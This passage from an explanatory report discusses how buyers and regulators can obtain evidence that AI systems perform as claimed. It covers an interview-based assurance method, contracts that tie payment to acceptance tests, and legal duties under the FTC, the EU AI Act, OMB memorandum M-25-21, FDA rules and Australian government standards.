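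The system as a whole gets one of four grades. The lowest means the assessor had too little access to judge, so a company can't earn a good grade by withholding evidence.

Kim and colleagues tried the method on two systems, each in an organisation with more than 1,000 employees. They interviewed four people about a private company's tool for tagging business documents, which the company had already shut down, and seven about a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, which was still in testing. They also presented the method to six experts in assurance, auditing or governance.

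The interviews revealed problems that an accuracy test would have missed. The company had built its tagging tool with little evidence that it was feasible, because leaders wanted to show they were doing something with AI. A designer said the team was "building something that no one was asking for". At the housing agency, an end user wanted to know how the tool affected people but had no way to find out. Three teams in succession had worked on the tool, and people struggled to answer questions about work done long ago. Kim and colleagues conclude that if an organisation can afford only one assessment, an early one may be the most valuable.

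Most of the experts found the method comprehensive and usable. Three warned that it could produce errors, for example because assessors differ in skill and judgement. One could not "fathom" any organisation they had worked with agreeing to third-party assurance.

This is early evidence, as Kim and colleagues say. They did not collect the two systems' data, performance results or documentation, so they tested the interviews much more than the grading of outcomes. An assessor with so little access might have to give both systems the lowest grade. Kim and colleagues also did not compare their method with an ordinary internal review, which might have found the same problems. The accounting firm PwC, which could profit from a market for AI assurance, sponsored part of the work. An inexpensive next step would be to have two teams grade the same system separately and measure how often they agree.

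### Tying payment to test results

A buyer can ask for assurance, but it has the most power to demand evidence before it pays. Suppose the hospital that wants to flag collapsed lungs agrees to pay $600,000 for the software and three years of use. (These figures are invented too.) The contract could divide the price like this:

| Stage | What the vendor must show | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Signing | A written performance claim that names the version and settings | $60,000 |
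| Acceptance test on the hospital's own X-rays | At least 180 of 200 collapsed lungs flagged, and at most 50 of 1,000 other X-rays | $180,000 |
| Three-month trial with radiologists | Radiologists read 90 percent of flagged X-rays within 30 minutes, and other X-rays wait no longer than before | $180,000 |
| Each year of use | The current version still passes the acceptance test | $60,000 a year |

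If the software fails the acceptance test, the hospital has lost only a tenth of the price.

The vendor needs a margin above the pass mark. Software that catches 90 percent of collapsed lungs in the long run would flag at least 180 of 200 only a little more than half of the time. Software that catches 93 percent would pass about 96 percent of the time, and software that catches 85 percent would pass about 3 percent of the time. The contract should also limit retries, because three attempts on fresh X-rays would raise the 85 percent software's chance of passing to about 8 percent.

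Updates are harder to handle because the hospital sees only 200 collapsed lungs a year and can't collect a new test set of that size every month. It can run the old and new versions on the same X-rays, which the vendor must never see, and compare their results case by case. The contract should require the vendor to give notice of every change and keep the old version available until the new one passes.

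If a version fails and the vendor can't fix it, the hospital needs the right to end the contract without a penalty and to take its data in a usable format. The FTC's settlement gave some of Evolv's customers a right to cancel, but only long after they had bought the scanners.

US federal agencies need several of these terms to comply with M-25-21, an April 2025 memorandum from OMB, the White House budget office. It requires agencies to test "high-impact" AI before deployment. An agency without access to the code, model or data must test the system another way, such as by querying the service and observing its outputs, or by giving the vendor evaluation data and obtaining the results. Querying the service is usually better, because the agency controls the test. The agency must also stop any high-impact use that doesn't comply. Without the right to test the system and end the contract, it could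 be left paying for a system it isn't allowed to use.

Standard clauses can spare each agency from negotiating its own terms. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the US government, has issued AI contract rules that agencies can use immediately, ahead of formal rulemaking (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). Some people who had commented on the proposal were relieved but still worried about how it would work in practice (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*).

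### Five sets of legal duties

A school or small clinic may not have the bargaining power to get such a contract, and the people a system is used to assess usually have no contract with its maker. Both groups depend more on legal duties. Most of these duties apply before deployment, but the FTC's advertising standard works mainly through enforcement afterwards.

| Rule | What the organisation must show | When | To whom | If it doesn't |
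|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTC advertising standard | Competent and reliable evidence for its claim | When it makes the claim | The FTC, if it investigates | Often an order first, then fines for breaking it |
| EU AI Act, Articles 9 and 15 | Tests against metrics and thresholds fixed in advance, and a declared level of accuracy | Before sale or use, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Customers and regulators | Fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover |
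| US memorandum M-25-21 | Tests that reflect expected real-world outcomes | Before a federal agency deploys high-impact AI | A reviewer inside the agency, and OMB on request | The agency must stop the use |
| US medical device law | Safety and effectiveness, often by comparison with a device already on sale | Before sale | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | The maker can't legally sell the device |
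| Australia's technical standard for government AI | Correct performance on metrics fixed in advance | At the formal testing stage | The agency itself | No penalty in the testing rules |

### Advertising claims in the US

The FTC requires companies to have evidence for a claim when they make it, a standard called substantiation. A company without that evidence can break the rule even if its claim turns out to be true, and testing the product afterwards doesn't undo the violation.

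It is less clear how much evidence is enough, and a company can't look up how many test cases it needs. *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025), a note on the Workado case by the law firm Crowell & Moring, says that the standards for AI claims are still developing and will probably require information about both training and testing.

The settlement did not fine Workado, but each later violation could carry a penalty of up to $53,088 at the 2025 rate. A company that has never faced an order faces a weaker threat. Companies must have evidence for a claim when they advertise it, but the FTC may not examine that evidence until customers have relied on the claim for years. California's ruling on Tesla's advertising also came long after sales had begun.

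### The EU AI Act

Article 9 of the EU AI Act, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires makers of high-risk systems to test them before sale against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". This is close to an acceptance criterion, but the maker chooses the thresholds, and the law requires only that they suit the system's purpose. The European Commission's *Article 15* also requires the instructions for use to state the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it, which gives every customer a written claim to check.

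These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation amending the Act, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses listed in Annex III, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that have their own EU safety laws. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives exam scoring, CV sorting, credit scoring and AI in robot-assisted surgery as examples of high-risk uses.

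Systems put on the market before those dates are exempt from the duties unless their design changes significantly. A company could start selling a CV-sorting tool in November 2027 and never have to meet the new requirements if it made no significant design changes. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, whether or not their design changes. The exemption spares companies from retesting old products, but it also gives them a reason to launch early and put off improvements.

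Most makers of Annex III systems will judge their own compliance. The Omnibus lists the kinds of AI that official outside assessors can apply to examine. The list covers regulated products and biometric systems such as remote face recognition, but not exam scoring, CV sorting or credit scoring. Someone rejected by a faulty CV sorter will therefore depend mainly on the maker's own test.

The European Union's *Article 99* (2024) sets the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The lower figure applies to small companies, and the Omnibus extended this to somewhat larger ones, called small mid-caps. A small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million would now face a maximum fine of €3 million instead of €15 million.

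### US federal agencies

The US memorandum already applies to AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety, even if a person oversees those decisions. Agencies must compare the system's expected benefits with their existing process, and a reviewer who did not help develop the system must look for gaps. These requirements have survived one change of party, from the Biden administration to the Trump administration (Friedler and Selbst, 2026, *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*).

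Agencies had until April 3, 2026, to comply or stop. The news site FedScoop asked 28 of them what they had done. Some, including NASA and the Labor Department, had met the requirements. Others had reclassified uses or still had work to do, and a few seemed to have missed the deadline.

Reclassification matters because the memorandum requires no test for a use outside the high-impact category. According to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), the government's personnel office said AI that helps evaluate job applicants probably falls outside that category. That may be right if recruiters read every application and the AI has little influence on them, but an agency would have to measure that influence to know. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reports that a watchdog has also told the Small Business Administration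 to classify its high-impact uses better.

The memorandum exempts pilots of limited scale and duration, which is sensible because a pilot is a way to gather evidence. An agency's chief AI officer can also waive a requirement that would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations, but the agency must publish a summary of its reasons. The memorandum does not bind states, school districts or private hospitals, so it would not have covered Michigan's fraud detector or the Los Angeles chatbot.

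### Medical devices and Australian government systems

In the US, software for diagnosing or treating disease can count as a medical device, and its maker then often needs the FDA's permission to sell it. The maker of a high-risk device has to provide reasonable assurance that it is safe and effective. Makers of most AI devices take an easier route and show that their product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale.

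That comparison may not show how well the device will work on a particular hospital's patients. Mondaq's *White House Memorandum Elaborates on Prior Executive Order* notes that M-25-21 presumes AI to be high-impact when it affects diagnosis or the medical functions of a device. A federal veterans' hospital would therefore normally have to test even an FDA-cleared device.

Australia's standard gives more detailed instructions than the US memorandum. The Australian Government's *Statement 26* requires agencies to keep formal test data separate from development data, give testers and developers some independence from each other, and define what counts as a pass. It also suggests repeating a test case when a system's answers vary and comparing the system with a reference, such as staff doing the work by hand. *Statement 27* requires agencies to check performance against pre-defined metrics and,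 if the system's requirements call for it, under different operating conditions.

Some of the standard's advice is weaker. It lists checking for statistical significance only as something agencies "should" consider. For off-the-shelf products, it suggests industry benchmarks and comparisons with competing systems, but an agency would learn less from these than from a test on its own cases.

### Costs, paperwork and new versions

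A test costs about the same for a small company as for a large one, because the number of cases depends on the claim being tested. A $100,000 test would take 10 percent of annual revenue at a firm that earns $1 million, but only 0.1 percent at one that earns $100 million. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the EU demands too much of high-risk systems and that the Omnibus only allows more time to comply. According to the Omnibus, late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities have made the burden heavier than expected. Government bodies face a similar problem. The Federation of American Scientists warns that agencies with few resources may struggle to build the same safeguards, including agencies whose tools matter most to people on low incomes.

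The Omnibus simplifies documentation for smaller companies, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Reducing their paperwork is easier to justify than reducing their testing, because a collapsed lung that an AI system misses is just as dangerous when the vendor is small. Buyers can share the cost of a test, so ten hospitals would each pay $10,000 for a $100,000 test. A small firm may also gain more than a large one from a credible outside test, because it has less of a track record to show customers.

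Paperwork can also replace evidence. Kim and colleagues worry that organisations may go through assurance for show, and suggest studying whether publishing the reports regularly would make organisations more accountable. Publication would help most if each report gave the system version, the test data and the number of errors, so that others could repeat the test.

Regulators could also rerun some tests at random. Suppose a vendor can save $100,000 by inventing a result. If the vendor has a 5 percent chance of getting caught, the fine must exceed $2 million to make cheating unprofitable. If regulators reran one test in four, and every rerun of an invented result exposed it, a fine of just over $400,000 would be enough.

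The objection that new versions make tests obsolete is strongest for general-purpose models. Buyers can partly address it by keeping a private test set and rerunning it on each new version, since much of the cost of a test comes from collecting and labelling the cases.

Since a 2022 change in US law, the maker of a medical device can ask the FDA to authorise a plan that describes future changes to the device and how the maker will test them. Changes that follow the plan need no new application. This works for updates that the maker can foresee, such as retraining on more X-rays. The developer of a general-purpose model may not know in advance which abilities an update will change, so its customers still need time to rerun their own tests before the update takes effect.
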